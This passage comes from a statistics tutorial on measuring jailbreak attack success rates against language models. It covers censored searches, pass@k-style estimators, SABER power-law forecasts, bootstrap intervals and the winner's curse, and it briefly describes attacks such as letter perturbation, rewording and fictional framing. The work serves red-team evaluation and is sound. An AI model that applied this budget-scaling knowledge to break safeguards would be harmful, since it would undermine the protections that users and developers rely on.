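is unbiased, which requires r to be at least 2. If the fifth success comes on attempt 400, for example, the estimate is 4/399, or about 1.0%. Haldane's approximate variance, r(N − r)/(N²(N − 1)), gives a standard error of about 0.56 percentage points.

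Statisticians call this method inverse sampling, and it suits rare events. With a fixed number of attempts, the standard error shrinks only with the square root of p, so it grows relative to p as successes become rarer. With inverse sampling, Lengyel gives the error as roughly p√((1 − p)/(r − 2)) for r of at least 3. Stopping at ten successes therefore gives a relative error of about 35% for any small p, whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The search takes r/p attempts on average, which is 1,000 when r = 10 and p = 0.01, and it never ends if p is zero.

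In practice the tester needs to cap the number of attempts, and a result that Girshick, Mosteller and Savage published in 1946 covers searches with a cap. Bibbona and Rubba (2011) state its general form in *Boundary crossing Random Walks, clinical trials and multinomial sequential estimation*. For any stopping rule that is certain to end, an unbiased estimate of p is the share of sequences that begin with a success, among all sequences of successes and failures that would have led to the same stopping point.

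When a search stops at its first success, only one order of outcomes leads to each stopping point, and that order begins with a success only if the search stops after one attempt (N = 1). The rule therefore gives the first-attempt estimate, with or without a cap on attempts. If a search stops at its r-th success or at attempt K, whichever comes first, the rule gives (r − 1)/(N − 1) when the r-th success occurs by attempt K. Otherwise it gives s/K, where s is the number of successes in the K attempts.

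In the example, inverse sampling with r = 2 and a cap of 100 takes about 47 attempts per goal and has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The ten-attempt minimum takes fewer attempts and is more precise here. Inverse sampling makes more sense when the tester wants the success probability of one particular goal, knows only that it is small, and can run enough attempts to use a larger r.

An unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. Bibbona and Rubba simulated 10,000 random walks that stopped on reaching a set height, a rule that favours upward steps much as first-success stopping favours successes. When the true probability of an upward step was 0.4, the plain proportion averaged 0.436 and the unbiased estimate averaged 0.400. The unbiased estimate also had the smaller mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation. At a true probability of 0.7, the plain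 proportion was still biased (0.727 on average) but had a slightly smaller mean squared error, 0.016 against 0.017. For a rate averaged over many goals, bias usually matters more, because adding goals reduces random error but not bias.

### Treat unbroken goals as censored

For an unbroken goal, the tester knows only that N would have been greater than the cap. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. The same problem occurs in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends, so their survival times are unknown.

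Leaving out censored goals makes a system look easier to break, because those goals would have taken the most attempts. In the example, the broken goals took about 18 attempts on average. Without a cap, the average over all goals would have been 51, since the easy goals need 2 attempts on average and the hard ones 100.

A better summary is a curve showing the share of goals broken within a given number of attempts. In the example, it starts at 25.5% after one attempt and reaches 55% after ten and 82% after 100. Its first point is the first-attempt estimate, and its height at k attempts estimates ASR@k for any k up to the cap. The tester doesn't have to assume that goals are equally hard. If she records the attempt number of every first success, she can draw the whole curve without extra attempts.

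When every goal has the same cap, each point is simply the number of goals broken so far divided by the number of goals. When caps differ, the tester can use the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Let n_j be the number of goals still under attack just before attempt j, and let d_j be the number first broken on that attempt. The estimated share still unbroken after attempt t is

S(t) = (1 − d_1/n_1)(1 − d_2/n_2)…(1 − d_t/n_t)

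The bank's test of ten goals had first successes on attempts 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The Kaplan–Meier product is 8/10 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.5, which matches the five goals out of ten left unbroken. Suppose money runs short in the 100-goal test, so a random half of the goals get only 10 attempts while the rest get 100. The plain share of goals broken is 68%, which is neither ASR@10 nor ASR@100. The Kaplan–Meier curve uses all the goals for the first ten attempts and only those still being attempted after that, so it recovers success rates of about 55% at ten attempts and 82% at 100.

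Researchers have started to use these methods for language models, mostly in long conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a method for training models that handle both images and text, applies the Kaplan–Meier formula to the first turn with an unsafe response and treats dialogues that stay safe for all ten turns as censored. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) censors its runs at step 20 and also reports the area under the survival curve. In the attack example, that area is the average number of attempts used per goal within the cap, which is about 33. This average is a sound way to report how long goals lasted, as long as the cap is reported with it.

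A tester can also report a median, but can calculate it only if the search breaks at least half the goals. In the example, the median is five attempts. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studied how long models stay consistent in adversarial conversations, gives its low-risk group a median survival of "7.8+" rounds under one of its models. The plus sign means the figure is a minimum, because the conversations reached the end of the test. A tester who broke only 40% of her goals within 100 attempts should likewise report the median as more than 100.

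#### Caps must not depend on the responses

The Kaplan–Meier curve assumes that goals with a short cap are no harder or easier than the rest. A tester can easily violate this assumption by giving up on a goal because the refusals look firm. The goals that remain under attack are then easier than the ones she abandoned, and the rest of the curve rises too quickly. The method in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) allows a tester to choose each cap using what she knows about the prompt before sampling begins, but not to change it in response to what the model then produces. If caps vary with the prompt, her analysis has to adjust for that. She may still stop at a success, because the curve records the attempt number of the first success.

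Davidov and colleagues use censored data to predict how many responses a model can give to a prompt before an unsafe one appears. For some prompts, the probability of an unsafe response may be as low as one in a million, so ten responses will almost never include one. They calculate a lower bound on the number of responses rather than estimate such a small probability. With suitable calibration, a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%, should take at least that many responses to produce an unsafe one. The guarantee holds for finite samples, but only for prompts from the same population as the calibration prompts.

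#### Early successes do not prove that later attempts are useless

First successes tend to cluster at the start of a search, which can make later steps look less useful than they are. Franco reports that the adaptive attacks usually succeeded within one or two refinement steps, and concludes that further iterations gain the attacker little. But the tree search was only three levels deep, so it had little room to succeed late.

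Goals that differ in difficulty produce the same pattern even if attempts never get better or worse. In the example, 47% of all successes come on the first two attempts. Among goals still unbroken, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 25.5% on the first attempt to 17% on the second and about 1% on the tenth. Each goal's p is constant, so the rate falls only because the easy goals drop out. Raising the cap from 10 to 100 still breaks another 27% of the goals.

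To draw any of these curves, a tester must record when each success happened, even if the search continues afterwards. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* shows what can go wrong. Its score discounts late successes by up to 20%. The paper describes a search that stops when it succeeds, but in the experiments PAIR used all 20 rounds on each goal. PAIR's discounted score is exactly 80% of its ordinary success rate on each of the three models tested (13.6% against 17%, 24.8% against 31%, and 48% against 60%). Every success apparently received the full penalty, as if it had come in the final round, so the score doesn't show how quickly PAIR succeeded.

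### What a likelihood model can recover

A tester can also fit a statistical model to the whole log, choosing the success probabilities that make the observed results most likely. The stopping rule causes less trouble here than one might expect. For a goal with s successes and f failures, the probability of ending at that point is

(number of possible orders) × p^s (1 − p)^f

as Bibbona and Rubba write it for the general case. The stopping rule affects only the number of possible orders, which does not involve p. The *likelihood* (this probability regarded as a function of p) is therefore the same up to a constant whether the tester planned N attempts in advance or stopped at her first success on attempt N.

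Early stopping can still bias the estimate. The value of p with the highest likelihood is s/(s + f), which is 1/N for a first-success search, and this estimate averages 0.26 when p is 0.1. The likelihood measures how well each value of p explains the log the tester has. Bias depends on all the logs she might have had, and the stopping rule changes which of those can occur.

When there are many goals, the result depends mainly on how the model assumes their probabilities are related. If the model uses one p for all goals, the maximum-likelihood estimate is total successes divided by total attempts, which is 2.5% in the example. If each goal has its own unrelated p, the estimate is 1/N for each broken goal and zero for the others, which averages 37%. A model with two groups of goals can recover the true 25.5%, given enough goals. All three models use the same log and a correct likelihood for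 the stopping rule, but the first two make assumptions that do not suit the data.

This kind of modelling is possible because first-success times depend on how much difficulty varies across goals. The share of goals still unbroken after n attempts is the average of (1 − p)^n over goals, so the shape of its curve against n depends on the mix of easy and hard goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* fits a Beta distribution of success probabilities, and its likelihood allows a different number of attempts for each goal. By the argument above, those numbers can be set by stopping at the first success.

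The tester can check the fitted model against the first attempts. If the model implies a mean of 15% and 26 of 100 first attempts succeeded, the model probably has the wrong shape. A model that passes this check can give a more precise mean than the first attempts alone, since it also uses the later ones. The model is less reliable for the hardest goals, because a goal with p = 0.0001 and one with p = 0 will usually both show no successes in 100 attempts.

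### When the search learns from its failures

So far, we have assumed that each goal has a constant p. This is reasonable if the search resends the same prompt in a fresh conversation, or draws a new random variation regardless of earlier results. The assumption fails for *adaptive* searches, which use each refusal to choose the next prompt. Davidov and colleagues point out that it may fail even when the search only repeats a prompt, because a chatbot that regenerates an answer may take its earlier answers into account.

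Suppose an adaptive search's chance of success rises by two percentage points with each attempt, from 2% on the first to 20% on the tenth. It succeeds on about 69% of such goals within ten attempts, but putting the accurate first-attempt rate of 2% into the formula for repeated attempts predicts only 18%. Haldane's estimate doesn't work here either, because there is no single p to estimate. Making all ten attempts regardless of success doesn't solve the problem. Once the search has found a prompt that works, it may send slight variations of it, and the later successes measure that prompt more than the search that found it.

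The share of goals broken within K attempts still has a clear meaning, because each search counts as one trial with one outcome. The curve by attempt number also validly describes that particular search. But readers can no longer interpret it as a mixture of goals with constant success probabilities, and a late rise in the success rate may show that the attacker is learning.

One attempt can take far more computation than another, so *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots risk against cumulative computation instead of the number of attempts. The computation needed to break a single model varied by up to about five times between categories of harm. On this axis the cap applies to computation, but unbroken goals are still censored at whatever limit the tester set.

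To measure how reliably an adaptive attack works, a tester has to repeat the whole search, each time with a new random seed and no memory of earlier runs, and record whether it succeeds within the cap. Nguyen and colleagues likewise warn that several responses within one run are not repeated trials of the procedure. One hundred responses from one adaptive search may show a lot about the path it took but very little about what the next search would do.

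Their own experiments show why the number of separate searches matters. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, an attack that repeatedly rewords its prompt achieved 64% of 50 goals with five searches per goal, each of up to five rounds, and 16% with only one such search. If the searches were independent and all goals equally hard, five searches with a 16% chance each would achieve about 58% of goals, near the observed 64%. Eight successes in 50 goals are too few to test that explanation, and running fewer searches also reduced the total number of responses. Still, reporting only "up to 25 responses" leaves out an important detail, which is whether they came from one long search or five short ones.

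A tester who restarts failed searches until one succeeds, then reports one success in that many searches, overestimates the chance that a search succeeds for the same reason that 1/N overestimates p. She can avoid this by running a fixed number of complete searches on every goal, such as three, and counting them all.

Even complete searches may not be independent if the attacker carries successful wordings from one goal to the next. Earlier successes then help with later goals, so changing the order of the goals could change the result. The tester can reset the attacker between goals, which measures an attacker who starts fresh each time. To measure one who accumulates experience, she must repeat the entire test, preferably with the goals in a different order each time.

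## Estimate success for a stated number of attempts

A tester who makes the same number of attempts on every goal, and continues after a success, can estimate ASR@k for any k up to that number. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives an estimator for pass@k, the rate at which at least one of k generated programs works. The same estimator can be used directly for ASR@k.

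The obvious method is to make k attempts per goal and count the goals with at least one success. This is right on average but noisy. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. The estimate for one goal is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The average over goals estimates ASR@k.

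Suppose the bank's tester makes four attempts on one goal and only the third succeeds. To estimate ASR@2, she can list the six possible pairs of attempts. Three pairs include the third attempt, so the estimate is 50%. The formula gives the same result, 1 − 3/6. With two successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimate of ASR@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

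The estimator is unbiased because any k of the n attempts, chosen without looking at the results, are themselves k independent attempts. They all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the formula averages over every possible choice of k attempts. Extra attempts make the estimate more precise. If p is 0.1 and the tester makes exactly ten attempts, her estimate of ASR@10 for that goal can only be 0% or 100%, with a standard error of 48 percentage points. With 100 attempts, the standard error falls to about 12 points. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100.

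*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the formula: the attempts are independent, and n is reasonably large relative to k. Independence matters more, because a small n only makes the estimate less precise, and the estimate is unbiased even when n equals k. The paper criticises evaluators who set n to the number of test cases run on a single program, which is only one attempt. A red-team tester would make a similar mistake by counting the turns of one conversation, or several verdicts on one response, as separate attempts.

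### Why the simpler formula is too low

Substituting c/n for p in the formula for repeated attempts gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which tends to be too low. With two successes in ten attempts, it gives 67% for ASR@5 instead of 78%.

The repeated-attempts formula is correct for the true p, but using the estimate c/n in its place gives a result that is too low on average. The chance of at least one success rises steeply when p is small and then flattens, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. Chen and colleagues instead explain the bias by noting that using c/n amounts to drawing k attempts from the n with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn several times.

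The error can be large. If p is 0.1, the true ASR@10 is 65%, but the simpler formula averages 49% with ten attempts and about 62% with fifty. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remained even when n was more than five times k. If two teams tested the same system, the one that made more attempts would therefore report a higher success rate on average.

### Data that stop at the first success

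The proof that the estimator is unbiased requires n to be fixed in advance. If a search stops at its first success, on attempt N, then c is always 1 and the estimator reduces to k/N for k up to N. A search that first succeeded on its twentieth attempt would get an estimated 25% chance of success within five attempts, even though its first five attempts failed. If p is 0.1 and the search has no cap on attempts, the estimates of ASR@5 average 67%, while the true value is 41%.

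A tester who stops at the first success on each goal can still estimate ASR@k from the share of goals broken within k attempts. She can't use the more precise estimator because she doesn't know whether later attempts would have succeeded.

### Why unequal difficulty matters

The estimator treats each goal separately, so it requires no assumption about how difficulty varies across goals. The tester does need such an assumption to estimate ASR@k when k is larger than the number of attempts she made.

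Difficulty can vary greatly. Chen and colleagues show three example programming problems that their model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. Over the whole test set, the model solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. If all the problems had been equally hard, 100 attempts would have solved over 99.9% of them.

A Beta distribution, from a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, is a common way to describe such variation. Its parameters are α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). A smaller α puts more goals near p = 0, and a smaller β puts more near p = 1. The simulations in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* include Beta(0.4, 4), which has a mean of 9%. Under this distribution, about 30% of goals have p above 10%, and another 30% have p below 1%, including 12% with p below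 0.1%.

With a Beta distribution, the expected share of goals still unbroken after k attempts is a product of k fractions:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails on an unbroken goal. With Beta(0.4, 4), the first attempt succeeds on 9% of goals. The eleventh succeeds on 2.8% of those still unbroken, and the 101st on 0.4%.

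| Attempts (k) | ASR@k with Beta(0.4, 4) | Formula with the average p of 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |

The last column applies to an attacker who makes each attempt at a different goal drawn at random. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99.9%. That figure is relevant to a developer who wants no harmful answers at all. It doesn't apply to an attacker who wants one particular answer, because all 100 attempts must then be at the same goal, which may be one of the hard ones.

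### How SABER forecasts a larger budget

Mingqian Feng and colleagues, who wrote the paper that simulates Beta(0.4, 4), propose a forecasting method called SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk). The tester first makes a modest number of attempts, n, on each goal and records the number of successes, c. She then fits a Beta distribution to these counts. Under the model, the probability of c successes in n attempts on a randomly chosen goal is

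C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β)/B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard function available in statistical software. This is the beta-binomial distribution. The tester chooses the α and β that make the counts for all goals together most likely.

The beta-binomial fit allows for uncertainty in each goal's p. For example, a goal with no successes in ten attempts might have a p of zero or 5%. A cruder method would calculate c/n for each goal and fit the Beta distribution to those rates as if they were exact.

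The fitted distribution then gives a forecast for a larger number of attempts, N. When N is large, the product of fractions is close to a power law:

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The factor in square brackets doesn't depend on N. For Beta(0.4, 4), every tenfold increase in N multiplies the unbroken share by about 10^(−0.4), or 0.40. The share falls from 26% after 100 attempts to 11% after 1,000.

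With a larger α, extra attempts therefore reduce the unbroken share faster. Feng and colleagues say in one passage that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but this contradicts their own formula, so readers should rely on the formula.

Their preferred version, the anchored estimator, starts from the ASR@n that the tester has measured:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

This removes β and corrects for some of the mismatch between the fitted curve and the data. If 26.4% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.264 × 0.398, or 89.5%. The exact value is 89.4%. The forecast would be 87% with an α of 0.3 and 92% with an α of 0.5.

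#### The test from 100 to 1,000 attempts

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests in all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They collected 10,000 attempts per request in each combination to establish the true ASR@1000. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request, forecast ASR@1000 from them, and repeated this five times. The anchored estimator had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors in the results table average 1.66.

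The baseline puts each goal's observed success rate, c/n, into the formula for repeated attempts. A goal with one success in 100 gets an estimated p of 1%, which implies a chance of over 99.9% that it breaks within 1,000 attempts. A goal with no successes gets a p of zero, so it is predicted never to break. The baseline's forecast of ASR@1000 is therefore almost the same as the observed ASR@100, and its 12-point error is roughly the rise between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The comparison shows that SABER predicts this rise well, but almost any sensible forecast of a rise would have beaten the baseline.

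SABER's largest error was 6 points. It forecast a success rate of 82.5% under one of the judges for an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that randomly alters the letters in a prompt, but the true rate was 88.6%. With other numbers of attempts, its average error in forecasting ASR@1000 was 2.3 points when it used 50 attempts and 1.3 points when it used 200.

The method can also estimate how many attempts an attack needs to break 95% of goals. In three cases forecast from 200 attempts, it predicted 466, 382 and 197, while the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The third case required little extrapolation, since the true number was only 23 more than the 200 attempts already made.

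#### What SABER assumes

SABER assumes that attempts on a goal are independent and have a constant p, so the tester can't apply it to the steps of an adaptive search. It also assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across goals. Feng and colleagues checked this fit in all twelve combinations. Nine passed, one was marginal and two failed, apparently because unusually many goals had success rates near 0% or 100%. Forecasts for the two combinations that failed were still within 2.3 points of the truth. The 6-point error came from the marginal one.

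A passing result only weakly supports forecasts far beyond the number of attempts tested. Those forecasts depend on the goals with very small p, and most of those goals show no successes in a run of 100 attempts. The data give the number of such goals but very little information about how their probabilities differ.

The fitted α also applies only to the attack, model, judge and set of goals used to fit it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even ordinary rewording of a goal, with no attempt to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

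### Other ways to forecast

SABER's power law resembles one that John Hughes and colleagues had found by experiment in 2024, when they introduced Best-of-N jailbreaking. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the earlier work fitted

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. When ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) is nearly the same as 1 − ASR@N, so the two laws agree and b plays the role of α. They can also be close at lower rates. If a tester fits the earlier law to the exact values of ASR@10 and ASR@100 under Beta(0.4, 4), it predicts 90% at 1,000 attempts, where the true value is 89%. The curve is simpler to fit, but SABER explains why a power law appears. On each individual goal, the chance of surviving N attempts falls exponentially. The average falls much more slowly because the goals that survive are increasingly the hard ones.

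Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast what happens when a model receives more queries, rather than more attempts at the same goal. They estimate the probability that each query produces a given harmful behaviour, then predict the largest probability in a much bigger set of queries. Unlike SABER, which depends on the goals that are hardest to break, this method depends on the queries most likely to produce the behaviour.

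The method converts each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy can be useful when the probability might be one in a thousand or one in a billion, though it would be poor for an ordinary success rate.

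Their comparison with another method shows how much the assumed shape of the tail can matter. Both methods used the same queries, but the other method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The bell curve underestimated the largest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. In predictions of the share of queries above a chosen probability, the bell curve was wrong by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000 on average, and the line by a factor of six or seven.

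Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts based on ten scores are sensitive to the particular queries tested. They provide no uncertainty estimates and assume that future queries will come from the same population. An attacker who changes tactics after seeing the model's answers would violate that assumption.

Angell and colleagues reduce the need for extrapolation by measuring small probabilities directly. They sample responses from an altered version of the model that complies more often, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original model's p. With this technique, called importance sampling, they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester who can only send messages can't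 use it.

### When some goals never break

A Beta distribution gives every goal a p above zero, so SABER predicts that ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. Some goals may be impossible to achieve, for example because a fixed filter blocks every response on a topic. If a share π of goals has p = 0, ASR@N cannot exceed 1 − π.

Suppose 20% of goals are impossible and the per-attempt success probabilities of the rest follow Beta(0.4, 4). ASR@10 is 33% and ASR@100 is 59%. A power law drawn through the share of goals still unbroken at those two points predicts an ASR of 75% at 1,000 attempts and 85% at 10,000. The true values are 71% and 77%, and the ASR cannot exceed 80%. The error is hard to notice at first because it is small.

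Feng and colleagues describe an extension that assumes a share π of the goals is impossible and multiplies the forecast by 1 − π. π is hard to estimate because 100 attempts are rarely enough to distinguish an impossible goal from a very hard one. The tester must either make many more attempts on the unbroken goals or report forecasts for several values of π.

This may matter more for robust systems than SABER's test suggests. In ten of the twelve combinations, the true ASR@1000 was 88% or higher, so few goals could have been impossible. SABER's errors were more often underestimates than overestimates. Results differ for other models. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each and without any attack. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer ranged from 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. It is unknown how many of the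 other 82% or so of requests would ever produce a harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B. The highest figures may include some judge errors, since a judge that scores 10,000 responses has many chances to make one.

A tester can check a forecasting method on her own data before relying on it. If she has made 100 attempts per goal, she can fit the model to the first ten and see how well it predicts ASR@100. If the prediction is poor, she has a strong reason not to publish a forecast for 1,000 attempts. Even if the prediction is good, the forecast for 1,000 may still be inaccurate.

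### Rankings that change with the budget

An attack that does better than another with one attempt can do worse with many. Suppose attack A always works on three of ten goals and never on the other seven, while attack B succeeds 10% of the time on every goal. With one attempt, A leads by 30% to 10%. B reaches 34% with four attempts and 65% with ten, while A stays at 30%. ASR@1 depends only on the average p, but ASR@k at large k depends mainly on how many goals have a p close to zero.

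Feng and colleagues observed a crossing of this kind on GPT-4.1-mini. With one attempt, ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a trained model to write additions to prompts, did better than random changes to the prompt's letters. By 15 attempts, the random changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 they had broken 93% of goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted distributions imply that one attempt succeeds about 27% of the time with ADV-LLM and 15% with random changes. Random changes overtake ADV-LLM because their α is higher, at 0.37 compared with 0.16. A tenfold increase in attempts therefore reduces the number of unbroken goals by about 57% with random changes, but only 31% with ADV-LLM. The fitted curves cross at about nine attempts, though the exact crossing point is uncertain.

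The ranking of target systems can also change with the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request. By 10,000 samples, the shares were 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen. In tests of code generation, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a single model also depends on the number of attempts. One of their models solved the most problems at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and at 0.8 with 100, because higher temperatures produce more varied answers, which help when only one has to be right.

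A reversal in a published comparison may have another cause. Nguyen and colleagues compared their rewording attack on Vicuna-7B with DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional story. The rewording attack scored 64% with five searches per goal, against 32% for DeepInception. With one search per goal, it scored 16%, against 66% for DeepInception.

In the first comparison, rewording was allowed up to 25 responses per goal and DeepInception was allowed one. In the second, each attack was allowed at most five. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the number of rewording searches also changed, so the number of responses alone may not explain the reversal. They didn't repeat the experiment and don't claim statistical significance.

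If both attacks had been given 25 responses, DeepInception would probably have matched or beaten rewording. It had already reached 66% with five responses, and more could only raise its expected rate, while rewording reached 64% with 25. The original ranking may therefore reflect unequal budgets, whereas the two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini changed places even though they had equal numbers of attempts.

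Plotting ASR@k against k shows where any curves cross. If the attacks differ greatly in the computation they use, the horizontal axis should show computation instead. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) compare attacks at equal total computation, counting both prompt preparation and response generation. They report that sampling more responses raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation. For GCG, generating the single final response took less than 0.01% of the attack's computation, so collecting 392 responses instead of one would add less than 4%. They also found that the ranking of models by safety can change when an evaluation counts repeated responses instead of one response at the most predictable setting.

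### Put an interval on ASR@k

An interval for ASR@k should usually reflect that the test goals are a sample. Another tester might have written different goals, some easier and some harder. All the attempts on one goal share that goal's difficulty, so 100 attempts on each of 159 goals provide much less information than 15,900 attempts on 15,900 different goals.

A simple way to do this is the *bootstrap*, a general method for estimating uncertainty by resampling the data. The tester first calculates the unbiased estimate for each goal. She then draws 159 goals at random from her 159, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their estimates. She repeats this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the averages is an approximate 95% interval. A quicker alternative is to calculate the standard error by dividing the standard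 deviation of the goal estimates by the square root of the number of goals.

With 159 goals whose success rates are drawn from Beta(0.4, 4) and 100 attempts on each, the standard error of ASR@10 is about 2.9 percentage points, so a typical interval runs from 35% to 46%. Ignoring that attempts are grouped by goal makes the standard error too small. For the single-attempt rate, treating all 15,900 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.23 points, but the correct figure is about 1.0.

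Resampling single attempts also brings back the downward bias of the simpler formula, because drawing with replacement duplicates some attempts. The tester should therefore resample whole goals, keeping each goal's attempts together. If several goals are near-copies, she should keep those together too.

Once an evaluator has made a reasonable number of attempts per goal, adding goals improves precision more than adding attempts. In the example, even an unlimited number of attempts per goal would reduce the standard error of ASR@10 only from 2.9 to 2.8 points, while doubling the number of goals would reduce it to 2.0. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, estimating α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 goals.

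To compare two attacks on the same goals, the tester resamples the goals and recalculates the difference in success rate each time. The tester uses the same resampled goals for both attacks because a goal that is hard for one is often hard for the other. In the second comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the gap was 50 percentage points on 50 goals. Its standard error can't be more than about 11 points, whichever goals the two attacks broke, so the choice of goals probably doesn't explain the gap. The interval doesn't cover differences between runs of a whole search, and measuring those would require repeated runs.

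Resampling goals is the wrong choice if the test covers every goal of interest, as it would if the bank cared about exactly ten prohibited actions and tested them all. The only uncertainty is then how the assistant would have responded to another set of attempts on those ten. The tester can estimate this by repeating the full set of attempts several times and comparing the results.

The bootstrap also fails when every goal has the same result. If the attack broke all 50 goals, every resample gives 100% and the interval has no width, although a new set of 50 might well include a goal the attack can't break.

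A forecast for more attempts than were made needs a wider interval. Feng and colleagues calculate one by putting a high and a low value of α into the anchored estimator. Their method treats the measured ASR@n as exact, but with 159 goals an ASR@100 of 74% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The tester can include both sources of error by resampling the goals many times, then refitting α and repeating the forecast for each resample. This still assumes the Beta distribution is the right shape, so the tester should also report how much the forecast changes if some goals can never be broken.

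## Report the best attack out of several

Testers often try many attacks and publish the success rate of the one that did best. Suppose a tester tries each of 50 attacks once on each of 25 goals. Every attack has a true success rate of 20%, but she doesn't know this. A typical attack succeeds on about five goals. The luckiest of the 50 succeeds on 9.8 goals on average, a success rate of about 39%. If she publishes that rate, she reports nearly twice the attack's true rate, even though she counted every result correctly.

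This is the winner's curse, and it also occurs when some candidates are better than others. Let r be the true rate of the best candidate. That candidate's score averages r. The highest score in the test is never below the best candidate's score and is sometimes above it, so the highest score averages more than r. No candidate has a true rate above r, so the highest score overestimates, on average, both r and the true rate of the candidate the tester picks.

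The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect in business decisions and called it the optimizer's curse. A company that estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate should expect that project to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased.

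### What determines the size of the excess

If all candidates are equally good, the winner's score exceeds its true rate by roughly

κ_K × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true rate, n is the number of attempts per candidate, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard bell curve. κ_K is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. In the example, the square root is 8 percentage points and the excess is about 18 points. The exact figure is 19, because success counts aren't quite bell-shaped. The next table gives the expected best score when every candidate truly succeeds 20% of the time.

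| Candidates | 25 goals each | 100 goals each | 400 goals each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 30% | 25% | 22% |
| 10 | 33% | 26% | 23% |
| 50 | 39% | 29% | 25% |
| 500 | 47% | 33% | 26% |

Testing each candidate on four times as many goals roughly halves the excess. The number of candidates matters less once it is large. With 25 goals per candidate, going from 50 to 500 candidates adds only about 7 points to the excess.

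The same luck makes the best of several defences look stronger than it is. If a vendor tests 50 versions of a filter on 25 attacks each, and every version truly lets 20% through, the best version will appear to let through only about 4%.

Real candidates usually differ in quality, which reduces the excess. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score best. Their model gives the excess as

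κ_K × e²/√(s² + e²)

where e is the standard deviation of the noise in each score and s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true rates. With 50 candidates and e = 8 points, the excess is 18 points if s is zero, 16 points if s is 4 and 13 points if s is 8. In the last case the winner scores about 45% on average and its true rate is about 33%. The tester has found an attack that is well above the 20% average, but its score still makes it look better than it is.

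A tester can also get an inflated score from a single candidate if she keeps it only when it passes a test. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the noise. Its measured effect is right on average, but when the change appears to help, the measurement is too high by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations.

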